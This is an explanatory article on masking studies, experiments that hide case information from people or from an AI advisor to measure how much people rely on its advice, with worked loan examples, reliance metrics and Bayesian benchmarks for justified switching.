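# Hiding input information to test whether people rely on AI advice

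## What a masking study is and what it measures

A masking study is an experiment on how people use advice from an AI. The researcher hides or degrades part of the information about a case, asks a person to decide the case with the AI's help, and records whether the person follows the advice and whether the decision is correct. The researcher can mask what the person sees, what the AI receives, or both. The researcher then compares these decisions with decisions on fully visible cases to measure the effect of the missing information.

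Suppose a participant has to judge whether a borrower will repay a loan. The screen shows the size of the loan and the borrower's job and credit history, but the researcher has masked the borrower's income. The participant answers "will repay" and rates their confidence. The screen then shows the AI's prediction that the borrower will default, and the participant changes the answer to "will default". The loan is an old one, so the researcher knows whether it was repaid, and the participant earns a few cents if the final answer is correct. For this trial, the researcher stores the first answer and its confidence rating, the advice, the final answer, the true outcome and which information was masked.

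The participant gives an answer before seeing the advice, so the researcher can see whether the advice changed that answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and it is now the usual design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice, and 20 of them asked for a first answer before showing the advice. Four used a one-step form, which shows the advice with the case from the start, so researchers cannot tell whether a participant followed the advice or would have given the same answer anyway.

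The reward can also affect what a study measures. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 online workers predict from eight attributes whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker did 20 practice cases and then 40 more, with a 10-second wait before they could submit a prediction. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents, on top of a base payment of $3. This gives people a reason to follow the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are, but little reason to work hard on their first answer, which earned nothing. First answers in such a design may therefore understate what people can do alone. Zhang and colleagues also told participants after every case whether they and the AI had been right, which let them learn how accurate the AI was. Without such feedback, participants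 have to judge the advice by how plausible it looks.

### Reliance, trust and how to count them

Reliance is the behaviour of letting an AI's advice determine or shift one's decision. Trust is an attitude, the belief or expectation that the advice is good, and it may or may not show in behaviour. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may have to rely on a system they trust little, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the relation between trust and reliance as non-linear. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance from participants' answers to the task. Older work often mixes up the two terms. For instance, Zhang and colleagues reported two behavioural measures as trust, but both measure reliance as defined here.

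In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave 306 participants ten loan applications each, with all eleven features of each applicant visible, including income. One group saw only the AI's prediction. Four other groups could also explore explanations of it with interactive tools. When their first answer differed from the AI's, participants in the prediction-only group changed to the AI's answer 31% of the time, compared with 57% or 58% in the groups with explanations. The questionnaire scales for trust in the system and for its perceived reliability showed no significant difference between the groups. The groups differed significantly only on the scale for how understandable and predictable the system seemed. With about 61 people per group, a modest difference in trust could have gone undetected, but measuring only trust would have missed a large difference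 in reliance.

Ten invented trials from one participant show how the behavioural measures work.

| Trial | First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repay | repay | repay | repaid |
| 2 | repay | repay | repay | repaid |
| 3 | default | default | default | defaulted |
| 4 | repay | repay | repay | repaid |
| 5 | default | default | default | defaulted |
| 6 | repay | repay | repay | defaulted |
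| 7 | repay | default | default | defaulted |
| 8 | repay | default | default | repaid |
| 9 | default | repay | default | repaid |
| 10 | default | repay | default | defaulted |

Unaided accuracy is how often a person is right without seeing the AI's advice. Here it is 70%, because seven of the ten first answers are correct. The AI's advice and the participant's final answers are also correct seven times each. The advice changed two of the participant's answers, correcting one and making the other wrong.

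The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the final answer equals the AI's. That holds in trials 1 to 8, so it is 80%. The switch rate is the share of cases with a first answer different from the AI's in which the participant changed to the AI's answer. The first answer differed in trials 7 to 10, and the participant switched in two of those four, so the switch rate is 50%. The rates differ because the agreement rate also counts the first six trials, where the participant reached the AI's answer unprompted. A second participant who agreed with the AI from the outset in nine trials and kept a different answer in the tenth would have an agreement rate of 90% and a switch rate of zero.

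If nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, the two measures are linked by a simple formula:

agreement rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × switch rate

where *a* is the share of cases in which the first answer already matches the AI's. In the table *a* is 0.6, and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 gives 0.8. This matters a good deal for masking, because hiding information from the person tends to change *a*. Say the blank income line lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 while the participant goes on switching in half of all disagreements. The agreement rate then falls from 80% to 70%, although the participant is exactly as ready to switch as before.

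Real studies show gaps of the same size. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, the agreement rate across all groups was 85% and the switch rate was 52%. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants each judged 50 cases with advice from one, three or five AIs. With one AI, agreement was 86% and switching 54% when participants predicted a person's income, compared with 80% and 33% when they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. By the formula, first answers matched the AI's in roughly 70% of cases in both tasks, so nearly all of the difference in agreement between the tasks came from how often people switched when they disagreed with the AI. In the reoffending task, agreement rose significantly, to 85%, when five AIs gave advice, but the rise in switching, to 40%, was not significant. Tsuchiya and Baba concluded that reliance had not increased.

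For these reasons the switch rate is the better measure of reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance the same way, as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgment. But a participant who never disagrees with the AI has no switch rate. With ten cases and a starting agreement of about 70%, each person contributes only about three disagreements, which probably helps explain why the switch rate in the loan study varied so much more between participants than the agreement rate did (a standard deviation of 0.41 against 0.16). A mask can also change which cases end in disagreement, so the switch rates in masked and unmasked conditions may be based on rather different cases.

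Denominators also need checking. The main text of Raees and Papangelis describes the switch rate as the percentage of decisions that users change after seeing the advice, which would be 20% in the table above. But the formula in their appendix divides only by the number of disagreements, which gives 50%.

Neither rate takes account of whether the advice was any good. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, as in trial 8. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right, as in trial 9. Trial 6 is where researchers part ways. The participant ends up with the AI's wrong answer, and what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view counts that as overreliance. But the participant held the same wrong answer before any advice appeared, and a newer approach therefore leaves such cases out. The newer approach fits better with the idea that reliance means letting the advice shift a decision.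 The choice has a large effect on the numbers:

- Counting every trial with wrong advice, the participant overrelied in two of three (trials 6 and 8, but not 10).
- Counting only wrong advice that contradicted the first answer, it was one of two.
- The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides by all disagreements, whether the advice was right or wrong, and gives one of four.

In the loan study, when wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, participants without explanations kept their answer 57% of the time. In the groups with explanations, participants kept theirs between 11% and 29% of the time, so much of the extra switching in those groups was overreliance.

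A more basic problem with labelling cases one at a time is that it can count a sensible decision as overreliance. If an AI is right nine times in ten and a person six times in ten, and nothing in a given case suggests which of them is mistaken, the person should follow the AI every time. Case-by-case labelling will still count this as overreliance the one time in ten that the AI is wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore compare a person's overall switch rate with the rate that a rational decision-maker would choose given the same information. That rate has to be calculated separately, and case-by-case labels remain common.

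### Other methods with similar names

Machine-learning researchers also remove information from a case, usually to find out which inputs a model uses. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) brought 26 such methods under one framework. Each method simulates the removal of a feature, such as income, and measures how the model's behaviour changes, without necessarily involving a human decision. A masking study may hide income from the AI in the same way, but it measures the decision of the person who receives the advice.

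A different kind of experiment leaves the case intact and withholds the advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or stayed silent on some decisions. The selective AI made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice they did get, and tended to make others less likely to accept it. These results show the effect of how often advice arrives, and provide little evidence about the effect of missing facts. In another variant, Zhang and colleagues had participants decide whether to hand a case over to the AI without seeing its prediction. Participants could not disagree with a prediction they had not seen, so the "switch percentage" reported for that condition is the share of all cases handed over,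 which is not a switch rate in the sense defined above.

In research on perception, a mask is an image that makes another image harder to see. In a typical trial from *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025), a picture of an object appeared for 17 milliseconds, and then a moving texture covered the same spot for 200 milliseconds. This limits how long the brain can process a picture that was shown in full. In the loan example, by contrast, the income figure never appears, and the participant has plenty of time to notice that it is missing.

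### Why hide anything?

One reason is that people make real decisions with incomplete information. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) reports that 7 million American adults have no credit record and another 25 million have records too thin to produce a score, together about one adult in eight. A lender considering such an applicant, with or without an AI, lacks information that is available for most others. An experiment in which every field is filled in may be a poor guide to what the lender will do.

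Gaps in the AI's information are just as common. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at a child-maltreatment hotline who used an algorithmic risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. Some of the displayed scores were wrong because inputs about families' earlier contact with the welfare system had been miscalculated, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, but staff could look up the correct records. They were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. That is encouraging, but the errors were accidental, and nobody had chosen which cases they would affect. A masking study creates the gap on purpose and can assign it at random, so that any difference in behaviour can be attributed to the gap.

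The other reason is that a gap shows whether people notice what they or the AI do not know. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, argue that people rarely stop to ask what they might be missing and so assume that what they have is enough. They tested this on 1,261 people, giving some the full account of a hypothetical situation and others about half of it. Gaps in the AI's knowledge may be even harder to keep in mind, because the person can see the facts that the AI lacks. Holstein and colleagues, in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), found that prompting people to think about this difference changed how they combined the AI's output with what they alone could see, though in more complicated ways than the researchers had expected.

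Suppose the researcher hides the income line and the switch rate goes up. Participants may now think better of the AI, or they may be less sure of their own answers without knowing the income. The central problem with the method is that the researcher can't tell which from the answers alone.

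## Choosing what to hide, from whom, and how

A researcher planning a masking study has to decide who loses the information, which feature to hide, what the participant sees in its place, how to hide it from the AI, and how to compare masked with unmasked cases. A poor choice on any of these can change reliance for reasons that have little to do with the missing information. The researcher can detect most of these faults in the data if they have recorded participants' first answers and the AI's accuracy in every condition.

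### Who loses the information

The person and the AI can each have a feature or lack it, which gives four cells. With income as the hidden feature in the loan example, they are:

| Who lacks the income figure | Compare with | Question the comparison can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The other three cells | How often do people follow the AI when both have the whole case? |
| Person only | Neither | Do people follow the AI more when they know less than it does? |
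| AI only | Neither | Do people follow the AI less when they have a fact that it lacks? |
| Both | AI only | With the same AI, what changes when people lose their private information? |
| Both | Person only | Do people who cannot see the income respond when the AI loses it too? |

Researchers can't tell how hiding information affects reliance without a condition to compare against. For example, if they hide income from participants only and find a switch rate of 60%, hiding it raised reliance if the rate with income visible would have been 40%, had no effect if it would have been 60%, and lowered reliance if it would have been 75%. It doesn't help much to compare hiding income from both the participant and the AI with hiding it from neither, because that changes the participant's knowledge and the AI's accuracy at the same time.

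Published experiments tend to compare two conditions that differ in who the information is hidden from. Zhang and colleagues compared hiding marital status from neither the person nor the AI with hiding it from the AI only. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared hiding photographs of houses from both with hiding them from the AI only, and Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, did the same with a personality rating for job candidates. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, every participant worked with a model that lacked three features. The study could therefore compare reminders about the missing features, which was its purpose, but could not measure the effect of the features being missing.

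In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) used a different two-by-two design with 227 radiologists. Each radiologist saw some chest X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI never received the history, so the design covers only "both" and "AI only". Its advantage is that the conditions without advice directly show how much the history helps radiologists working alone.

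Masking also changes how far the person's information overlaps with the AI's. Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, list twelve ways people and models differ, grouped under the definition of the task, the input, the internal processing and the output. These include access to different information, past experience, the objective each pursues and how each communicates uncertainty. A masking study is meant to change only access to information, so the researcher has to hold the rest constant. Hemmer and colleagues, for example, left confidence scores out of an experiment comparing two separately trained AIs because the scores would have differed along with the advice.

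Rastogi and colleagues then simulated the effect of overlap. Each simulated case had ten independent features, and the outcome was their sum plus random noise. A simulated person and a model shared *z* of the features and split the rest equally, and each learned to predict the outcome by linear regression from 8,000 cases. Rastogi and colleagues combined the two predictions on 2,000 new cases using the best possible weights for each case, so the results are a ceiling that real people are unlikely to reach. They measured two kinds of complementarity:

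- Within-instance complementarity means that both contribute to the answer on the same case. It equals 1 minus the average squared difference between the person's weight and the model's, so it is 1 when they share every case evenly and 0 when one of them decides each case alone.
- Across-instance complementarity means that the person contributes more on some cases and the model more on others. It is the variance of the weights, and reaches 0.25 when each of them decides half of the cases alone.

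Within-instance complementarity was highest when the person and the AI saw no features in common. As the overlap grew, it fell and across-instance complementarity rose. When the overlap is small, the researcher should ask for a probability or a price, because a participant who can only answer "repay" or "default" has to side with either their own opinion or the AI's.

In the simulation, each side holds 5 + *z*/2 features, so more overlap also means better unaided predictions. Each missing feature adds 1 to the expected squared error and the noise adds another 1, so each side's error is 6 − *z*/2. It falls from 6 with no overlap to 2 with eight shared features. Meanwhile, the correlation between their errors rises from 1/6 to 1/2 because their shared noise makes up more of the remaining error. In masking studies, hiding income from the person likewise changes both the overlap and the person's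 accuracy, and hiding it from both the person and the AI adds a source of shared error. Researchers should therefore report unaided accuracy and the correlation between errors for every cell.

Overlap also affects how much real people gain from advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence and so counts shared evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made this mistake. In the model, such a person always benefits from the AI when the overlap is low, but a weak AI makes their decisions worse when the overlap is intermediate. A mask that changes the overlap can therefore change how much the advice helps, even if people treat the advice exactly as before.

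### Which feature to hide

The hidden feature must matter to people as well as to the model. Researchers often pick one from a ranking of feature importance, which describes only the model. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) shows how far the two can differ. Participants predicted, without AI advice, whether defendants would reoffend. Some saw five risk factors and others saw the same five plus ten more, such as employment and substance use. The extra factors improved a statistical model's ranking of defendants by risk but did little or nothing for people's rankings, so hiding them from people would have made little difference. In one dataset, with all fifteen factors available, 80% of the defendants who reoffended were in the half that the model rated riskiest, compared with 58% for people's ratings and 50% expected by chance.

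A pilot study can check this by measuring unaided accuracy with and without the feature. Hemmer and colleagues ran a pilot to confirm that photographs help people price houses. In their main experiment, the average unaided error was $251,282 without the photograph and $200,510 with it. If first answers are equally accurate in both conditions, the mask probably removed nothing participants were using, so an unchanged switch rate isn't evidence about how people respond to missing information.

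The pilot also needs a measure fine enough to detect the difference. In two of Lin and colleagues' datasets, 9% and 29% of defendants reoffended. "Will not reoffend" was the best guess for almost everyone, with or without the extra factors, so the share of correct yes/no answers hardly changed even for the model. The extra factors improved only the ranking, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen non-reoffender.

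A more formal check comes from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They measure how much a feature could add to what people's answers already contain:

added value = *R*(answers and feature) − *R*(answers alone)

where *R* is the best average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could reach with that information. To estimate it from a pilot, the researcher trains one model to predict outcomes from people's unaided answers and another to predict them from the answers plus the feature. The researcher then compares the payoffs of the decisions each model recommends. If participants could see the feature and its added value is still large, they are leaving much of it unused, and it is a poor candidate for hiding from them. A small value means either that they already use it or that it is worthless, and the comparison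 of unaided accuracy with and without the feature shows which. In data on detecting faked videos, for example, a flickering face had more to add to people's judgments than to the AI's, so people were underusing that clue.

Features can also duplicate each other. In the house-price study by Holstein and colleagues, the three hidden features were individually the most predictive of price. But giving the model the type of heating raised its accuracy by only 0.8 points, compared with 6.2 points for the rating of materials and finish, because other features already provided most of the same information. Ten of the twelve practice houses also had the same type of heating. Only 4% of participants said they had taken heating into account, compared with 62% for bathrooms and 51% for the rating.

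### What the participant sees instead

Participants may draw conclusions from the fact that a value is missing. If they see no income figure, for example, they may suppose that the applicant refused to give one and judge the loan riskier. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) presents a theoretical model with two kinds of reader: a naive reader, who updates only on the values shown, and a sophisticated reader, who also considers the rule that decided which values to show. If that rule is a coin toss, the choice carries no information and both readers should reach the same conclusion. But participants don't usually know that the choice was random, and the way a value is hidden affects what they guess about why it is missing.

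If a row is deleted, someone who has never seen the complete table can't tell that anything is missing. Lin and colleagues took this approach in their short descriptions, which simply left out the ten extra factors. Deleting rows suits a study of how people decide with less information, but not a study of whether they notice a gap. Marking a row "not available" shows people the gap, but it can also make them wonder why the figure is missing and whether the AI lacks it too.

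Guo and colleagues left the rows in place but hid what they meant. Participants pricing houses saw the year of remodelling and the rating of materials as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", with rescaled numbers, so they could infer that the AI might be using something they couldn't interpret. Some participants also saw an explanation listing how many dollars each feature added to or took off the AI's prediction, which could have helped them begin to work out what the numbers meant. This could not affect their first guesses, because Guo and colleagues collected all of those before showing any AI output, but it could affect first guesses in a study that alternates them with advice.

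Blurring an image or adding noise lets the researcher hide more or less of it, but affects some images much more than others. The researcher can check for this by comparing unaided accuracy across pictures. Hemmer and colleagues used pictures distorted this way in their second experiment, and the AI had also trained on distorted pictures. A participant who sees a blurred picture cannot tell whether the AI received the same version or a clear one. In redacted text, the length of the black bar and the words around it help readers guess what is underneath. Using bars of equal length removes the length clue.

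A researcher can test whether participants treat a missing value as evidence by deleting the row for one group and marking it "not available" for another. Both groups have the same facts, so if the second group answers "default" more often before seeing any advice, participants are treating the label as evidence about the borrower.

Hiding information may also improve decisions. In a numerical exercise with about 1,500 homes, Guo and Spiess found that a simulated reader did better with up to ten well-chosen features than with all 43. Some facts mislead more than they help, so a mask may raise unaided accuracy, which is another reason to measure it.

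### How the AI loses a feature

The researcher can retrain the model without the feature, or keep the model and give it either a blank or a typical value. These methods produce different errors. For example, suppose a linear model predicts default risk from income and one other fact, such as job grade, both scaled to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The weight on income is *b*, the correlation between income and job grade is *r*, and the number of standard deviations between the average income and zero dollars is *c*.

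| Method | Added squared error | If *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without income | *b*²(1 − *r*²) | 0.36*b*² |
| Fill in the average income | *b*² | *b*² |
| Feed in zero dollars | *b*²(1 + *c*²) | 5*b*² |

Retraining does the least damage because the model learns to use job grade as a stand-in for income. Filling in the average leaves the old weights unchanged, so the model underestimates the risk of poor applicants and overestimates that of rich ones. Feeding in zero makes the model treat every applicant as having no income, which pushes all its predictions towards default. This fault shows up as a sudden rise in the share of "default" advice. Rastogi and colleagues avoided it in another simulation, where the person had nine features and the model had only the tenth, with zeros replacing its true value in some cases. Their features had an average of zero, so zero was also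 the typical value, but using zeros in the same way in real loan data would give a very different result. In their simulation, within-instance complementarity and the accuracy of the combined prediction both rose with the share of true values.

Even with retraining, the loss of accuracy is hard to predict. When Zhang and colleagues removed marital status, the most important feature in their income model, accuracy fell only from 84% to 83%. Removing three features from Holstein and colleagues' house-price model lowered its accuracy from 80.6% to 69.8%. A small drop suggests that the hidden fact adds little to the AI's prediction, so participants have little reason to overrule it. After a large drop, the AI gives more bad advice, and participants may switch to its answer less often because they can see its mistakes, without considering what information it lacks.

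To separate the two effects, researchers can match the AIs on accuracy. Guo and colleagues gave one house-price model all six features but added noise to them, and gave another model only the four that participants could read. Their average errors were 14.3% and 14.5%, respectively. Across all explanation conditions, advice from the six-feature model reduced people's percentage error by 6.2 points and advice from the other by 6.0, a small difference in the expected direction. However, the noise adds random mistakes that a real model with those features would not make. Hemmer and colleagues instead chose 15 pictures on which their two AIs had the same error rate. On the full test set, one AI had an error rate of 34% and the other 27%, so the chosen pictures made the first look better than it was. With either method, the researcher should report the AI's accuracy on the cases that participants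 saw.

### People, order and cases

If each participant judges both masked and unmasked cases, differences between people cancel out, so the study needs fewer participants. Agarwal and colleagues chose this within-person design because radiologists are expensive to recruit. In one version, each radiologist worked through the four information conditions in random order and never saw the same patient twice. In another, they judged every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so they would forget the earlier reading. In a third, they always saw the X-ray without the AI first. Agarwal and colleagues found no effect of order on diagnostic quality, but radiologists got faster as they became familiar with the screen.

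In Chen and colleagues' study, all participants judged 20 job candidates without the personality rating and then 20 with it. Between the phases, they received new training that included the rating and a notice that the AI did not have it. Any change between phases could therefore come from the rating, the training, the notice or practice. Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups don't have this problem. If half the participants did the phases in reverse order, a difference between the halves would reveal an order effect, but those who started with the rating would know what was missing in the second phase.

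A between-person design avoids this by assigning each participant to only one condition. Hemmer and colleagues used this design with the same AI in both groups, and calculated that they needed 86 people to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. Detecting a difference half that size would take roughly four times as many people.

Feedback strongly affects what participants learn during the study. In a dataset where 11% of defendants were rearrested for violence, Lin and colleagues found that people were right 60% of the time without feedback. With feedback after every case, they reached 83% by their last ten answers. Those without feedback kept overestimating the risk, even though the instructions repeatedly stated how rare rearrest was. In a masking study, feedback can also teach participants to work around the missing information, so that hiding it has less effect over time. Plotting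 the switch rate against trial number will show whether this happens. Holstein and colleagues gave feedback on 12 practice houses and none on the 12 test houses, so participants couldn't learn from feedback during the test but could still apply what they had learned in practice. Even participants who had received no reminder about the hidden features learned to use the two useful ones.

Researchers should pay for correct first answers as well as correct final ones. Otherwise, the switch rate may include people who rushed the first answer and had no considered opinion to give up. Very fast first answers with near-chance accuracy suggest rushing. Chen and colleagues paid 7.5 cents for each correct answer, first or final. Holstein and colleagues offered prizes for the top 10%, which may encourage participants to gamble on unusual answers.

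The choice of cases can distort all of these measures. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many cases on which the AI had low confidence, so an AI with a test accuracy of 83% or 84% was right on only 75% of the cases participants saw. Holstein and colleagues chose houses so that the missing features would have raised the predicted price for half of them and lowered it for the other half. If the missing features had always made the model's price too low, participants could have done well by adding a bit to every prediction. But all participants saw the same houses, so one odd house could sway the result. Guo and colleagues reduced that risk by drawing 12 houses at random for each participant from a pool of 733.

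Cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too, as Zhang and colleagues found. Few participants will then start with a correct answer that wrong advice could change, so a measure of overreliance may depend on a handful of trials. Counting the pilot trials by whether the first answer was right and whether the advice was right will show whether there are enough.

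## Working out how much reliance is justified

A switch rate of 60% may be too high or too low, depending on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the participant. Researchers can calculate the best rate for each condition before collecting the main data. They need participants' unaided accuracy in that condition, the AI's accuracy on the same cases, and how often both are wrong on the same case. A pilot study can provide the unaided accuracy.

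### A worked example

Suppose half the borrowers in the loan study default. The AI is right 75% of the time. Participants are right 80% of the time when they can see every feature and 60% of the time when income is hidden. Assume for now that errors are independent, so a participant is no more likely to be wrong on loans the AI gets wrong than on loans it gets right.

In an example with 100 loans, the AI is right on 75 and wrong on 25. With all the information visible, the participant is wrong on 15 of the loans the AI gets right and right on 20 of those it gets wrong. The participant and the AI therefore disagree on 35 loans, and the AI is right on 15 of these, or 43%. With income hidden, the participant is wrong on 30 of the loans the AI gets right and right on 15 of those it gets wrong. They now disagree on 45 loans, and the AI is right on 30 of these, or 67%.

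This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *m* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's,

P(AI right, given disagreement) = *m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

Dividing the AI's odds of being right by the person's is a quicker way to get the odds that the AI is right when they disagree. The AI's odds are 3 to 1 and the person's are 4 to 1 with income visible, so the result is 3 to 4.

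A participant who always takes the likelier answer should never switch to the AI's answer when income is visible and always switch when it is hidden. Hiding income therefore raises their agreement with the AI from 65% to 100% and lowers their accuracy from 80% to 75%. They correctly believe in both conditions that the AI is right 75% of the time, so they agree more only because they know less about the loans.

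Now hide income from the AI too, and suppose that it is also right 60% of the time. The participant alone is right on 24 loans in 100 and the AI alone is right on another 24, so a disagreement becomes a coin toss. The same calculation for all four conditions gives:

| Who lacks the income figure | Person right | AI right | They disagree | AI right when they disagree | Best switch rate | Best final accuracy |
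|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 75% | 35% | 43% | 0% | 80% |
| Person only | 60% | 75% | 45% | 67% | 100% | 75% |
| AI only | 80% | 60% | 44% | 27% | 0% | 80% |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 48% | 50% | any | 60% |

Every switch rate in the last row gives the same accuracy, so the researcher can't use accuracy to tell whether participants noticed that the AI had lost the income figure too. The researcher has to compare switch rates instead, and can't call any of them a mistake.

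Suppose real participants switch in 30% of disagreements when income is visible and in 60% when it is hidden. Compared with the table, they switch too often when income is visible, which lowers their accuracy by 1.5 points, and too rarely when it is hidden, which lowers it by 6 points. Without the table, the rise in switching could be mistaken for growing overreliance.

The best switching rate jumps from 0% to 100% as soon as the person becomes less accurate than the AI, because participants in the example can't tell which of their answers are doubtful. Real participants usually have some idea. Suppose that with income hidden, a quarter of the files are still clear enough for them to be right 90% of the time, and on the rest they guess and are right 50% of the time. Their overall accuracy is still 60%. If the AI is right 75% of the time on both kinds of file, they should keep their answer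 on the clear ones and follow the AI on the rest. They would then switch in 83% of disagreements and be right 79% of the time.

In their framework for measuring reliance, Guo and colleagues define the rational baseline as the accuracy of always following whichever of the person or the AI is more accurate overall, which is 75% here. The rational benchmark is the accuracy of choosing the better answer in each case, which is 79% here. The gap of about 4 points is the most that participants can gain by deciding case by case which answer to follow. The table above has no gap, so a study with those numbers could not show complementary performance however well people used the advice. A pilot should record confidence as well as answers so that the researcher can estimate the gap.

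Unequal base rates also change how much reliance is justified. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One positive flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If one flags the patient and the other does not, the chance is only about 2%. When they disagree, a doctor who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore accept the AI's all-clear but reject its alarm. In such a task, the researcher needs a separate benchmark for each direction of disagreement.

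### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

The person and the AI often judge a case from the same information, so their errors are rarely independent. In the condition with income hidden from the participant only, independence implies that both are wrong on 10 loans in 100. If their errors are correlated and both are wrong on 20, with each as accurate as before, they disagree on 25 loans instead of 45, and the AI is right on 20 of those 25, or 80%. The participant should still follow the AI, because the more accurate of the two is always right in most of the disagreements. But agreement is now weaker evidence. When the participant's first answer matches the AI's, the chance that it is right falls from 82% to 73%.

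Researchers can be misled in the same way. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) notes that two independent advisers who are each right with probability *p* disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). When neither the participant nor the AI has the income figure, each is right 60% of the time, so they would disagree on 48% of loans if their errors were independent. If they share many errors and disagree on only 30%, a researcher using the formula would estimate that each is right 82% of the time. Hiding the same fact from both is likely to produce shared errors, since both will tend to misjudge the same low earners.

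If the AI makes predictions for the cases that pilot participants judged unaided, the researcher can count how often only the person was right and how often only the AI was right. These counts give the benchmark directly, without assuming independence.

Shared evidence can also distort how people use advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* treats a case as a pool of clues, with the person and the AI each having some of them. It measures overlap by λ, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI has ten equally informative clues and the person has eight of them, λ is 0.8. Hiding one shared clue from the person lowers λ to 0.7. Hiding it from the AI, or from both, lowers λ to 7/9, or about 0.78.

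Correlation neglect is the name for counting these shared clues twice. The paper works out the cost for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If λ is below 0.5, even a weak AI helps a person who neglects the overlap. Above 0.5, the AI helps only if its precision (one divided by the variance of its error) is greater than

(τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

where τ_H is the precision of the person's own evidence and τ₀ is the precision of what they knew before seeing the case. Suppose both are 1 and λ is 0.6. An AI with a precision below 0.4 then makes the person's estimates worse. Between 0.4 and about 1.2, the person and the AI together do better than either alone, and above that the AI does better alone. Someone who allowed for the overlap would never do worse for having seen the advice.

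In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) extended this model to questions with two answers. They also added a parameter for the weight a person gives the AI's evidence, as a fraction of the rational weight. They call it trust, but they infer it from behaviour, so it is closer to reliance as defined here.

Their formulas can be applied to the loan example with everything visible, assuming participants can weigh how strongly their own evidence and the AI's evidence point to an answer. With no overlap, a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time could reach 86% together. If the person already has nine-tenths of the AI's evidence, they can reach at most 80.2%. A person who neglects the overlap gets 79.6%, slightly worse than working alone. In this example, overlap removes nearly all the benefit of the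 advice, and correlation neglect lowers accuracy by only another 0.6 percentage points.

In the model, giving the AI too little weight can partly offset correlation neglect. If a person gives a weak AI's evidence full weight, the AI can do harm once λ exceeds 0.5. If they give it half weight, that threshold rises to 0.75. A low switch rate may therefore protect people who can't tell how much of the advice repeats what they already know.

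Kong and colleagues estimated the parameters from an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The usable data covered 315 workers. Overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. By subject, it was about 0.2 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. With so little overlap, Kong and colleagues could not estimate precisely how much people allowed for it, but they could rule out the complete neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found in radiologists.

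The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the AI's help, although they gave its evidence only 0.285 times the rational weight. With GPT-4o, they followed the AI in 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule that used the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question would have followed the AI in 92% and raised final accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. But with Llama, the same kind of rule scored 1.4 points lower than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. A benchmark based only on accuracy and confidence can therefore underestimate how well people can do when the advice comes with text they can check.

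### When the person does not know how good the AI is

The calculations so far assume that participants know how accurate the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, instead consider a rational person who knows how good their own estimates are and how the AI's estimates compare with theirs, but not how accurate the AI's estimates are. For example, a scientist can easily ask a language model to forecast hundreds of experiments, but has to run the experiments to find out whether the forecasts are right. Byun and Wilder ask when such a person can use the advice and be sure of doing no worse than if they had ignored it.

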